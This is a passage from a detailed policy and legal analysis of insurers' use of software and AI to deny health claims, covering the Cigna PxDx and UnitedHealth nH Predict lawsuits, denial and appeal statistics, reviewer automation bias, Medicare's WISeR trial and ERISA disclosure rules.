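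The patients could also have asked for their claims to be processed again, but they did not. The judge noted that courts can order this if the administrator used the wrong standard and the patient might be entitled to benefits under the right one. This remedy would suit a patient whose file nobody read, because she would have to prove only that the plan might owe her the money, and a qualified person would then decide.

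### Why pressing a button was not enough

The fiduciary claim depended on a sentence in the plan documents. According to the complaint, Cigna's policies state that medical necessity determinations are made "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that medical directors did make these determinations, noting that the patients themselves alleged that its doctors used PxDx to deny claims in batches.

Judge Drozd rejected that interpretation. He assumed, without deciding, that the plans gave Cigna discretion to interpret their terms, which would require him to accept any reasonable reading. But he found that Cigna's reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. It would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and he called that an abuse of discretion.

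This ruling supports the distinction between making a decision and signing off on one. The plan promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity, so the director had to make that determination. Pressing a button was not enough, although the person pressing it was a licensed physician with authority to refuse, and the button may have been a genuine legal formality. The judge did not need to consider whether software can ever exercise discretion, because the plan had assigned the decision to the medical director.

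The judge reached a similar conclusion about a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna again pointed to its doctors, but he answered that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision. He also rejected Cigna's argument that ERISA expressly preempted the claim, because he read the statute as a regulation of insurance.

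In this ruling, Judge Drozd decided only whether the complaint described a violation, so he had to assume that its factual allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure. Cigna formally denies the allegations and can still try to show that its doctors did more. The judge also did not say how much review would satisfy the plan. A court could still find that the software had made the decision even if a doctor spent two minutes with a summary of the patient's notes.

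In its motion to dismiss, Cigna did not dispute that it was acting as an ERISA fiduciary, although administrators often describe their work as ministerial. In its later answer, Cigna reserved the argument that it was not a fiduciary for some of the conduct and said that courts should defer to its decisions.

### Where the Cigna cases stand

Cigna answered the complaint in May 2025. It admitted using PxDx on Rentsch's claim for laboratory tests in 2016 and on services that Abbas received in February and April 2023, and said it denied some of those services after the review. It denied using PxDx on a CT scan that Abbas had also complained about. The three remaining patients had been in plans sponsored by SunRun, Lennar Homes and Anywhere Real Estate, but none of those employers is a defendant.

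By August 2026, only Dababneh and Rentsch remained as named plaintiffs. That month, lawyers for the two sides, Simeon Morbey and Richard Nicholson, signed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned at least eight witnesses. The two sides proposed giving the patients until October 29, 2026, to request class certification, which would let them represent everyone affected. Written arguments on that request would end in March 2027. The trial was already scheduled for November 30, 2027.

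A second class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is proceeding in federal court in Connecticut. Lawyers in the two cases are using the same search terms for documents and have agreed that each Cigna witness will testify only once before trial. The short delay in the California case came from negotiations in *Snyder* over when Cigna's remaining corporate representative would testify.

The effect of these cases could depend on class certification. The patients can argue that one process treated everyone the same way. Cigna maintains in its answer that the claims involve "highly individualized facts", an awkward position because the process it is defending compares codes. But individual facts do affect who lost money, since some patients never owed the unpaid bill and others had received a test their plan excluded. An order to change the process would avoid much of that difficulty, because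 the court would not have to calculate each patient's loss.

### The Labor Department's case against UMR

The bulk-denial case that the Labor Department settled was against UMR, which administers self-funded employer plans. The department sued UMR in a Wisconsin federal court in 2023, alleging that it denied emergency room claims based on diagnosis codes alone, without considering what a sensible layperson would have thought at the time. The department also alleged that UMR denied claims for urine drug tests in bulk, without checking whether each test was medically necessary.

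Denying the drug tests in bulk is different from excluding them from coverage. If a plan covers such tests when they are medically necessary, an administrator that refuses every one has not applied the plan's terms, even if it treats every claim the same way. Some of the tests may have been unnecessary, but nobody can know which ones without reviewing each patient's case.

These denials may not have involved AI. An administrator could deny every drug test with a single instruction to refuse a billing code, and could deny emergency claims with a list of accepted diagnoses. An employer would therefore learn more by asking its administrator which denials go out without anyone reading the patient's records than by asking about AI.

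The department relied on UMR's fiduciary duties and the federal claims rules, so its argument could also apply to an administrator whose plan documents never mention a medical director. The department could also sue on behalf of many plans without finding a patient who could prove that software had denied her claim. But because the case settled, no court decided whether denying medical claims without individual review by itself violates ERISA.

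### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* concerns people in Medicare Advantage plans, so ERISA does not apply. The case began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The patients allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of physicians to cut off coverage for care after a hospital stay.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool for stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. The tool uses the experience of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much function she may regain, and what help she will need afterwards. Staff can then arrange home care or safety equipment before the patient leaves.

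UnitedHealth says that people make every coverage decision. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that a stay is still medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physician medical directors. The company says the physician reviews the patient's clinical information under Medicare's criteria and does not rely on nH Predict.

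UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility. This resembles EviCore's threshold for sending requests to reviewers. Suppose nH Predict estimates 14 days for one stroke patient and 25 for another, and the coordinator schedules their reviews accordingly. The first patient faces a possible denial 11 days sooner, even if the physician who reads her file has never seen the prediction. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment and that Medicare requires periodic assessments.

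The patients go further and allege that the tool replaced the physicians' judgment. They may lose if the evidence shows only that the tool affected the timing of reviews, even if earlier reviews led to more denials. This is because UnitedHealth's promise was about who would make decisions, and a physician would still have made them.

The best-known number in the case is the patients' allegation that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. No court has tested this allegation. The figure is not an error rate for nH Predict, because the strongest cases are the most likely to be appealed, as with other Medicare Advantage appeals. A 90% reversal rate would still be a good reason to audit the denials that nobody appealed.

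### The contract claims against UnitedHealth

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because the Medicare Act preempted them. Deciding those claims would have required him to judge whether patients needed more care, or whether UnitedHealth's clinical decisions were reasonable. He let two claims continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith in carrying out the contract.

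Those claims survived because UnitedHealth told Medicare Advantage members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The statement appears in the company's "evidence of coverage", the document that describes what a member's plan provides. The court can compare that statement with what the company did without deciding what Medicare should have covered. In June 2025 the judge confirmed that the patients could sue only over breaches of the document's terms.

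UnitedHealth's wording is looser than Cigna's. A nurse is clinical staff, so a nurse's denial might satisfy UnitedHealth's statement but not a promise that a medical director will decide. In its defense, UnitedHealth has made the stricter claim that only physicians issue denials, and the patients can test that claim against the company's records.

UnitedHealth wanted the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, but the court refused. The magistrate judge then ruled in March 2026 on what the company must hand over (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

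| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Records of its design, purpose, approval and use, and the names of its developers | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Money | Records of the naviHealth purchase that concern claims for care after a hospital stay, or expected savings on them | Company-wide value, revenue and profits |
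| Staff | Records of evaluation, pay and discipline for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on such care | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Records of its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and the members' names | |
| Investigations | Records of government inquiries into nH Predict or other AI used on these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

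The patients will not see nH Predict's source code, but they may not need it, because it would show how the tool produces an estimate of 14 days but not whether a coordinator felt free to disregard it. Pay and discipline records can show that, especially if the company marked down staff whose patients stayed longer than predicted. An employer that wants to know whether its administrator's reviewers have real authority could ask for the same kinds of records, with names removed.

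Some of the records must go back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth began using the tool, so that the patients can compare its practices before and after. The magistrate judge cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests that the software may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and stricter human reviewers could have increased denials too.

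*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to request class certification. Fact discovery closes in March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the patients also argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for decisions by medical staff and did not get them. On this theory, a member could have lost money even if a physician would have denied the same care. On August 10, 2026, UnitedHealth asked the court for permission to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from challenging in court a price that a regulator has approved. The patients replied that the company had known of their theory for years and had raised the defense too late.

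### Promises in the plan documents

The surviving claims against Cigna and UnitedHealth depend mainly on what the companies told members about who would make coverage decisions. Neither judge found that patients have a general right to a human decision. The California statute gave some Cigna members a separate argument. The Labor Department made a broader argument against UMR, but the case settled without a ruling on it.

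The Cigna ruling is a warning to employers whose plan documents already promise a decision by a medical director. ERISA requires fiduciaries to follow the plan documents, and a court may find a breach if the administrator's doctors only sign off on lists of denials. An employer may not know that its documents contain this promise, since the administrator often supplies the wording. It should compare the text with what the administrator's reviewers do.

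The rulings also create an awkward incentive, because an insurer could reduce its risk by deleting the plan's reference to a medical director and writing that it will determine medical necessity "using such methods as it considers appropriate". If software denied a patient's claim under that plan, she could not use the argument that succeeded against Cigna's motion. She would have to rely on the duty of prudence, the claims regulation or state law, all of which are less certain.

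The existing promises still matter. Judge Drozd enforced the words "by a Medical Director" even assuming that Cigna had discretion to interpret them, so an employer that uses similar words can expect them to require more than a sign-off. It is still unclear how much more they require, and a court may have its first opportunity to decide when it considers the evidence about what Cigna's doctors did with each batch.

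## Evidence on whether human reviewers catch wrongful denials

A plan's promise that a medical director will decide medical necessity helps patients only if the director catches mistakes that the software would have let through. There is little public evidence on how often that happens. Insurers in some markets publish their denial rates and how often they reverse denials on appeal, but neither figure gives the share of denials that were wrong. In WISeR, Medicare's trial of AI-assisted review, a clinician is supposed to review every denial, so the trial has no comparison group to show what the clinicians add.

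### Ten thousand proposed denials

Suppose software proposes 10,000 denials in a year, and 800 of them are wrong because the plan covers the care. Human reviewers check every proposal and never approve care that the plan excludes. The outcome for patients then depends on how many of the 800 errors they catch.

| | Reviewers catch 25% | Reviewers catch 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials corrected | 200 | 600 |
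| Wrongful denials sent to patients | 600 | 200 |
| All denials sent to patients | 9,800 | 9,400 |
| Appeals, if 1% of patients appeal | 98 | 94 |
| Wrongful denials among the appeals, if errors do not affect who appeals | 6 | 2 |

Both plans could truthfully tell members that a person reviews every denial, but the first wrongly denies care to three times as many patients. Appeals would reveal little of this difference, because even if wrongly denied patients were ten times as likely to appeal, 540 of the 600 would not.

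The 8% error rate is an assumption, but it is lower than the 13% that the federal audit found among denials that Medicare Advantage plans had already issued.

### Denial and reversal rates

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures for prior authorization. A federal rule required insurers in several public programs to post their 2025 rates by March 2026, and KFF collected them from 14 of the largest insurers. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) is the best source on bills submitted after care. It covers individual policies sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace.

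| Market | Type of decision | Denied | Reversed, of those appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Non-urgent prior authorization, 2025 | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | Non-urgent prior authorization, 2025 | 14% | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans | Non-urgent prior authorization, 2025 | 18% | 43% |
| HealthCare.gov plans | In-network claims after care, 2024 | 19% | 34% |

The prior authorization figures exclude prescription drugs. They are also averages of the largest insurers' rates, weighted by enrollment, because insurers do not have to publish the number of requests behind each percentage. KFF reports a Medicare Advantage denial rate of nearly 8% for 2024, but that figure comes from a count of requests across the program, so the difference between the two numbers does not establish that denials rose.

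The 34% in the last row is the remainder after the 66% of appealed denials that KFF says insurers upheld. The counts in the same analysis, 165,863 upheld out of 262,982 appeals, imply a reversal rate of 37%. The difference may arise because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which publishes the data, withholds very small numbers.

Insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims, and patients appealed roughly three in every thousand. Only 5,881 claims are known to have reached external review.

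### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A reversal rate covers only the people who appealed, and they are not typical. The plan above sent out 9,800 denials, 600 of them wrong. If 60 of the wrongly denied patients and 40 of the correctly denied patients appeal, and every appeal is decided correctly, the plan reverses 60% of appeals, although only about 6% of its denials were wrong.

The second plan sent out 9,400 denials, 200 of them wrong, an error rate of about 2%. If 30 of those 200 patients appeal, along with 20 whose denials were correct, it also reverses 60% of appealed denials. An employer comparing the two plans by their reversal rates would think they were equally careful.

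A reversal may not mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service. If a doctor requests a back scan but sends the physical therapist's notes only with the appeal, even the most careful reviewer might have denied the first request. A reviewer can prevent that denial only by noticing that the notes are missing and asking for them.

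Low reversal rates are just as hard to interpret. Among the large HealthCare.gov insurers, Health Care Service Corporation reversed 16% of appealed denials and Centene 54%. Health Care Service Corporation may make better initial decisions, or its appeal reviewers may be less willing to overturn them.

Each program's rules also matter. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general of the federal health department has suggested that this makes plans review first appeals more carefully. If so, that could explain part of the 67% rate, which would then be partly a sign that the appeal works.

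The only way to measure the error rate is to have qualified people check a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, against the full record. The federal audit did this for Medicare Advantage.

### What employer plans report

These figures exclude most people covered by employer plans. The Affordable Care Act also requires non-grandfathered employer plans to report claims data, but KFF notes that the government has so far applied the requirement only to plans sold on HealthCare.gov.

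Some states' figures include group as well as individual coverage. Connecticut's largest insurers denied 14% of claims in 2024, and Vermont's insurers denied 8.5%. A national summary from the NAIC puts the rate at 16%, excluding pharmacy claims. None of these figures includes self-funded plans, because state reporting laws don't apply to them. The insurers' trade association gave the ERISA Advisory Council a much lower estimate of about 4%, but the rates were calculated differently. For example, HealthCare.gov insurers leave out claims that they first denied and later paid on resubmission.

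The ERISA Advisory Council asked the Labor Department to find a way to collect useful data on claims and appeals, perhaps by adding questions to the Form 5500 annual report. Few health plans file that report, so new questions alone would not provide data on most plans.

Better counts of denials would also require better categories for the reasons behind them. Among the reasons that HealthCare.gov insurers gave for in-network denials, 5% were medical necessity, 25% were administrative problems, and 36% were "other." Molina Healthcare of Mississippi attributed 38% to medical necessity, while Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona attributed 97% to a missing prior authorization or referral. Differences that large probably reflect how insurers organize and label their reviews as much as what patients asked for. A plan that has clinicians decide only the denials labeled "medical necessity" may therefore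 give them very few cases.

### How a recommendation can sway a reviewer

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when they would have decided differently after examining the case themselves. A reviewer who sees "does not meet guideline" before opening the notes may look for evidence that the software is right and stop when she finds some.

In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and two colleagues at Stanford (2026) worry that a tool can give reviewers a preconceived answer just by assembling and summarizing the evidence. A summary that opens with "no documented physical therapy" steers the reader even if it includes no recommendation. They also report a concern that insurers press reviewers to follow the software's recommendations closely to cut costs.

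Hiding the software's recommendation until a reviewer has reached her own view may help if she defers out of habit, but it changes little if she defers because her manager counts disagreements against her. An employer that sees reviewers agree with the software 98% of the time cannot tell from that number whether they are deferring out of habit, deferring under pressure from managers, or agreeing because the software is right that often.

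A good recommendation should change a reviewer's mind, and software can make her more accurate overall while making her less likely to catch its mistakes. Suppose a reviewer working alone decides 850 of 1,000 requests correctly, and software decides 920 correctly. With the software's help, she correctly decides 874 of the 920 cases it got right and only 32 of the 80 it got wrong. Her total rises from 850 to 906, so patients as a group are better off. But if those 80 cases were no harder than the rest, she would have decided about 68 of them correctly on her own.

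The reviewer's overall accuracy rises from 85% to nearly 91%, and a company could honestly advertise that gain. But she has become much worse at the 80 cases the software gets wrong, which are the ones where an employer relies on human review as a safeguard. She is also less accurate overall than the software alone. A useful study of claims reviewers therefore has to report their accuracy separately for correct and incorrect recommendations, because average accuracy can rise even when reviewers catch fewer of the software's errors.

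Heavy workloads probably make reviewers less likely to catch wrongful denials. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics of Medicare's trial expect busy clinicians to defer to AI. A clinician can skip the notes in an easy case without consequence, and a quota gives her a reason to treat more cases as easy. In the extreme case, such as the 1.2 seconds per denial alleged against Cigna, the reviewer has no time to read even a summary that might bias her.

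### How accurate the software is

Mello and colleagues write that concrete evidence of how well AI tools work in insurance "remains scarce", and that many insurers do not document the accuracy of the models they use or test them for bias. Employers therefore have to rely heavily on vendors' figures, which can cover less than they seem to.

Humata Health handles requests in Oklahoma for Medicare's trial. Its chief executive says its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval, according to *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, a KFF Health News report published by CBS News. This figure does not measure how often the system approves requests it should not, or how often the company's reviewers correct the cases the system passes to them.

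Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests deserve approval. The system immediately approves 792 of them (88%) and none of the other 100. Reviewers receive the remaining 208 requests, of which 108 deserve approval. A reviewer who assumes that each of these requests is probably invalid will be wrong more than half the time. Reviewers can therefore still have a difficult job even when the tool never denies a request and instantly approves most valid ones.

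Mello and colleagues give two reasons to expect errors from such tools. Medical records often leave out a patient's circumstances, such as whether anyone at home can help her after an operation. A model's training data may also predate changes in coverage policy. If a plan dropped its physical therapy requirement for back scans in March, a model trained on the previous year's decisions may still apply it. A reviewer who knows the current policy would easily catch that error, but she would miss the patient's home circumstances unless she called the doctor, because the notes she reads omit them too.

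### Learning from past denials

A model that predicts coverage decisions must be trained on examples labeled with the correct decision. The cheapest source is the insurer's own records of past requests and what it decided on each. Mello and colleagues argue that training on these records can entrench old mistakes, because it treats every past denial as reliable evidence that the care was inappropriate.

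If reviewers wrongly refused 100 of 1,000 past scan requests, mostly for patients whose leg weakness appeared late in the notes, a model trained on those decisions would learn to refuse such patients. It could still score close to 100% when tested on other decisions by the same reviewers, because the test would contain the same kind of error as the training data. To discover the problem, independent specialists would have to decide a sample of the old cases again.

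The Stanford researchers identify a second way that mistakes can persist. Some tools use an insurer's past behavior to predict which denials a doctor could overturn on appeal. If the insurer has rarely reversed its denials, the tool will predict that appeals are unlikely to succeed, and doctors who trust it will file fewer of them. The insurer then has an incentive to keep rejecting appeals.

Weak human review can also reinforce a model's errors, because some models learn from which of their outputs people accept. If a hurried examiner accepts a false statement about a patient, the error gets through and such a model learns to treat the statement as correct. In assessments at Stanford's hospitals, researchers found that some staff who prepare coverage requests understood very little about how generative AI works or where it fails. They suspect that insurers' claims staff, who often lack clinical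 training and work under severe time pressure, may have the same difficulty.

All three risks are based on reasoning, and the researchers do not estimate how many wrongful denials they cause. The first does not fully support either side, because the bad examples came from an earlier system that relied on people and older software, and returning to that system would not remove the errors. In an interview with Norman and Tahir of KFF Health News, Mello said that AI could "replicate a bad human system", and that the team had found "real positives alongside the risks".

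Most of the benefits they describe come before or after the reviewer's decision. Software can approve requests that clearly qualify, which spares patients a delay and leaves reviewers more time for hard cases. It can help a doctor's office find the physical therapy notes and attach them to the request, so the plan doesn't deny it for missing information. After a denial, it can help the insurer explain its reasons clearly and help the doctor choose which decisions to contest and draft the letter. Because so few people appeal, a tool that prevents 100 denials for missing paperwork could help more patients than one that improves appeals.

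### Results from Medicare's WISeR trial

WISeR, a trial run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), covers 13 services, including spinal steroid injections. Figures on its results come from very different kinds of sources. In a June letter, the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026) asked CMS for the number and percentage of requests approved and refused in each state. CMS told Healthcare Dive that it would answer members of Congress directly. Some internal records became public after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes much of the program's design, sued for them.

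| Finding | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|
| Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months | CMS status report, released through EFF's lawsuit |
| The Washington vendor, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved | The same report |
| One Washington contractor approved 47% of the requests it decided through March 30 | Advocates at the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund |
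| Texas approved 62% of requests on the first try | Federal and company officials' estimate, relayed by advocates |
| Responses took 15 to 20 days, against 1 to 3 days before | University of Washington's medical system, in a senator's report |
| Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5% | University researchers' letter in a medical journal |

The advocates' 47% figure, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, is consistent with the official record that Virtix refused more requests than it approved. The 62% figure for Texas deserves less weight because two sources describe it differently. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports it as a first-try approval rate, but *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, uses it in a comparison involving requests that people approved after the AI had refused them.

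None of these rates measures how many refusals were wrong. Medicare chose these services because it suspected waste and fraud, so a careful reviewer might refuse many requests. KFF reports that traditional Medicare refused about 23% of prior authorization requests in 2024, before the trial, though for a different set of services.

The study of service use is the strongest of the six pieces of evidence, but it does not test whether human reviewers catch wrongful denials. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes how Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the change in service use in the six states during the first half of 2026 with the change everywhere else. This comparison removes the effect of national trends. It gives good reason to think that the program reduced these services, but Neprash said that the researchers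 cannot yet tell whether the missing care "was wasteful or necessary".

Individual cases provide the only direct evidence about the reviewers, and it is unfavorable. The KFF Health News report that CBS News carried describes two. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet received a denial that cited numbness. Another doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. If clinicians reviewed these refusals, as the program requires, they missed errors that a glance at the chart should have revealed. The doctors suspect that AI invented the details. Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of any such errors, and a tired person could also have made them. These anecdotes do not establish how often such errors occur, but the requirement for clinician review evidently did not prevent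 them.

The vendors' pay may weaken the safeguard. CMS pays a vendor for a refusal that stands, based on the average regional cost of the service, and pays nothing for one that the doctor overturns by resubmitting or appealing. A vendor therefore earns as much from a wrongful refusal that nobody contests as from a correct one. CMS also lowers the rate for vendors that score poorly on speed and accuracy, but EFF found in the records that this reduces payment by only 5% to 10%. A vendor that lost the full 10% could make up the money with about 11% more refusals that stand.

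Clinician review has also been slow, although it is hard to tell how much of the delay is due to software problems. CMS wants answers within three days, but its records include a request that had waited 83 days. TechTarget reports that the agency demanded information or corrective plans from at least four of the six vendors in the first three months. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective plan because it had missed its deadlines, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

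Delay can do as much harm as a denial. Senator Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* describes the case of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington state whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. The program refused his injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30 after his doctor appealed, more than seven weeks after the first request. Cantwell wants the program repealed and chose a sympathetic case, but it shows that a patient can wait weeks for treatment even when an appeal succeeds.

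The Ohio vendor, Innovaccer, instead told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. That cost Medicare some savings, but it put the risk of an unfinished system on the payer. An employer whose administrator falls behind on reviews could choose the same default for low-risk care.

### The case for a better model and fewer reviewers

Opponents of mandatory human review can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that an employer who wants to reduce wrongful denials should choose whichever process produces the fewest, even if no person takes part in most decisions. Reviewers disagree with one another, tire during the day and work to quotas. Mello and colleagues themselves point to evidence that many past denials were wrong, whether people or older software made them.

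In the earlier example of 10,000 proposed denials, reviewers who catch a quarter of the 800 errors leave 600 wrongful denials in place. At 15 minutes per review and $100 an hour, the reviews cost the plan $250,000. If a better model working alone on the same requests made only 300 wrongful denials, patients would face half as many as they do with the reviewers.

The plan could then spend part of the money on audits. Three specialists might each spend half an hour on every denial in a random sample of 500, which would take 750 hours and cost $150,000 even at $200 an hour. With a 3% error rate, they would expect to find about 15 mistakes. If ten of those came from one misread plan term, correcting the software would prevent perhaps 200 wrongful denials the next year. A reviewer who spots the same problem usually corrects only that patient's claim.

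Better software also makes the reviewer's job harder. If the share of wrong proposals falls from 8% to 3%, she sees an error about once in 33 cases instead of once in 12, and may read for a whole morning without finding one. People seldom stay alert for something they almost never see, so her catch rate could fall just as the remaining errors become less obvious.

An audit still comes too late for a patient who has already gone without care. Fifteen patients in the sample would get an apology and a late approval, but about 285 others would not learn of the error until the plan searched for similar cases. Reviewers who caught a quarter of the better model's errors would still spare 75 people a wrongful denial.

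The employer can also use both better software and reviewers, so the disagreement is over whether the reviewers would still catch enough errors to justify the expense. At $250,000 for 75 corrections, each correction would cost about $3,300, before counting any mistaken approvals. If the reviewers caught three-quarters of the errors, the cost per correction would fall to about $1,100. An employer might gladly pay either amount to correct a refused cancer treatment, but not a refused $900 scan.

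The opposing case also depends on showing that a model does better than reviewed decisions on the plan's own claims. A vendor's claim of accuracy against past decisions would not be enough, for the reason the Stanford researchers give.

### A comparison that would settle it

An administrator could test the question on closed files without risking anyone's care. Independent specialists would first decide each file from the complete record, without knowing what the plan or the software had decided. The administrator would then assign the same files at random to different processes and measure each against the specialists' answers:

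- software alone
- a reviewer who sees the software's recommendation from the start
- a reviewer who records a decision before seeing the recommendation
- a reviewer with no software

The sample should include approvals as well as denials, so that a process cannot score well just by approving everything. It should also include enough patients with rare conditions to show whether errors fall mainly on them. The results should include delay and cost, since a patient can be worse off with a perfect answer after six weeks than with a slightly less reliable one the same day.

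A smaller test would measure the catch rate directly. The administrator could mix 200 files that specialists consider wrongly denied into the reviewers' ordinary queue and count how many of those denials the reviewers overturn. The files would have to be unmarked, because reviewers would read known tests with unusual care. With 200 files, a result of 25% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish weak review from good review. The administrator would also have to keep the test decisions from reaching real patients.

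If software alone did clearly better than every arrangement with a reviewer, including for patients with unusual conditions, only accountability, the plan's promises and the law could justify human review. If reviewers who decided before seeing the software's recommendation caught far more errors than those who saw it first, the employer should keep the reviewers but have the screen hide the recommendation until they decide.

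### Changing how reviewers work

Mello and colleagues recommend that a medical professional assess complex requests without an AI tool having first summarized the file and recommended a denial, and they accept that this will save less time. They base this advice on their account of how summaries shape judgment, and their policy brief does not report a trial of it. Without AI, a hurried reviewer may also miss a crucial line on page 38 of the notes that software could have found. To reduce that risk, a plan could let reviewers search the file with AI after they record their first view, and require them to give a reason if they then change it.

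They also want insurers to train staff in the tools' common errors. Training is cheap and sensible, but a reviewer who knows that a summary may omit things still needs time to open the file. Training would probably help most if it used real mistakes from the plan's own claims, such as the case of the patient whose chart ruled out numbness four times.

Medicare Advantage's automatic outside review is the arrangement with some measured results. Plans there reversed a larger share of appealed denials than insurers in Medicaid managed care or on HealthCare.gov, where an upheld denial does not automatically go to an outside reviewer. The programs serve different people and cover different services, so the outside review may account for only part of the difference. But if the inspector general's explanation is right, people review a denial more carefully when they know someone independent will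 look at it next. An employer could apply the same pressure to first decisions by sending an outside physician a random sample of denials, including ones no patient contested.

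## What participants are told about the use of AI

Outside auditors can find wrongful denials that nobody contests, but patients can spot some mistakes more easily. A worker knows whether she finished physical therapy and whether her leg is weak, but she can use that knowledge only if she learns why the plan refused to cover her scan. Federal rules already entitle her to much of the explanation, though they do not expressly require the plan to tell her that it used software in the decision.

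### Four kinds of disclosure

A plan can tell members that it uses AI at all, that it used AI on a particular claim, what criteria and data the tool relied on, and who made the decision.

A general statement that the plan uses AI is mainly useful before anyone files a claim. An employee choosing between two plans can take it into account, and a union can raise it in bargaining, but an employee who is offered only one plan can do little with it. In Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients suing Cigna allege that their plan documents never disclosed that computers might make coverage decisions. One of them, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, says that if she had known, she would not have enrolled or would have paid less.

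A patient who is told that software worked on her own claim has the evidence that Kisting-Leung lacked when she tried to challenge PxDx, Cigna's code-matching process. But this does not help the patient judge whether the denial was wrong.

Knowing the criteria and data behind a denial lets a patient correct a mistake. If the letter explains that the guideline requires six weeks of therapy and that the plan found records of only two, she can send the missing notes. For most patients, the criteria and data are the most valuable information, regardless of whether a person or a program made the decision.

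A patient who knows who decided a claim can hold the plan to its promises, such as a promise that a medical director will determine medical necessity. Samantha Dababneh, another of the Cigna patients, received a letter refusing to pay for a vitamin D test. According to Clarkson Law Firm, the letter indicated that PxDx had reviewed her claim, but it was signed "Cigna Healthcare", with no doctor's name. She could not tell from the letter whether a doctor had looked at her claim.

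### What a denial notice must contain

The claims regulation, in the current eCFR text, requires a written or electronic notice that the patient can understand. It must include:

- the specific reasons for the denial
- the plan provisions behind it
- any further information the patient needs to supply, and why
- how to appeal, the deadlines, and the right to sue
- any internal rule, guideline or protocol the plan relied on, or an offer of a free copy
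- for a denial based on medical necessity, the clinical explanation or an offer to provide it free

The Affordable Care Act rules add to these requirements for most employer plans.

Nothing on this list expressly covers the method a plan used to reach its decision. The Cigna patients allege that PxDx was the reason for many denials and that Cigna should therefore have disclosed it. That stretches the ordinary meaning of "reason", because a tool is a way of finding that a claim fails some test. The patients have a better argument about accuracy. If software only compared two codes, "not medically necessary" is misleading, because it suggests that someone considered the patient's condition. "The diagnosis code on your bill is not on our list for this test" would be accurate and would show the doctor's office what to fix.

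The eCFR text requires plans to give people claiming disability benefits more information than people claiming health benefits. Their first denial notice must explain why the plan disagreed with the professionals who treated them. It must also provide the internal rules the plan relied on, or state that none exist, and mention the right to a free copy of the claim file. A health plan does not have to mention that right until it denies an appeal, and few patients reach that stage.

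Plans must also describe their claims procedures in the summary plan description, the document that explains the plan to members. This includes the procedures for utilization review, which checks whether care is medically necessary. The rule does not mention software, but if an administrator runs every scan request through a scoring tool before a nurse sees it, a description that leaves out the tool is incomplete.

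Better rules would not help if plans ignored them. Patient advocates told the ERISA Advisory Council that notices often omit information the regulation already requires, and that ERISA has no penalty for omitting it.

### Whether a score belongs in the claim file

A patient who appeals can request free copies of everything "relevant" to her claim. Under the regulation, this covers anything the plan relied on, and anything "submitted, considered, or generated in the course of making the benefit determination", even if the plan did not rely on it. It also covers records showing that the plan followed its own safeguards in making the decision, and any policy statement about the denied treatment for the patient's diagnosis.

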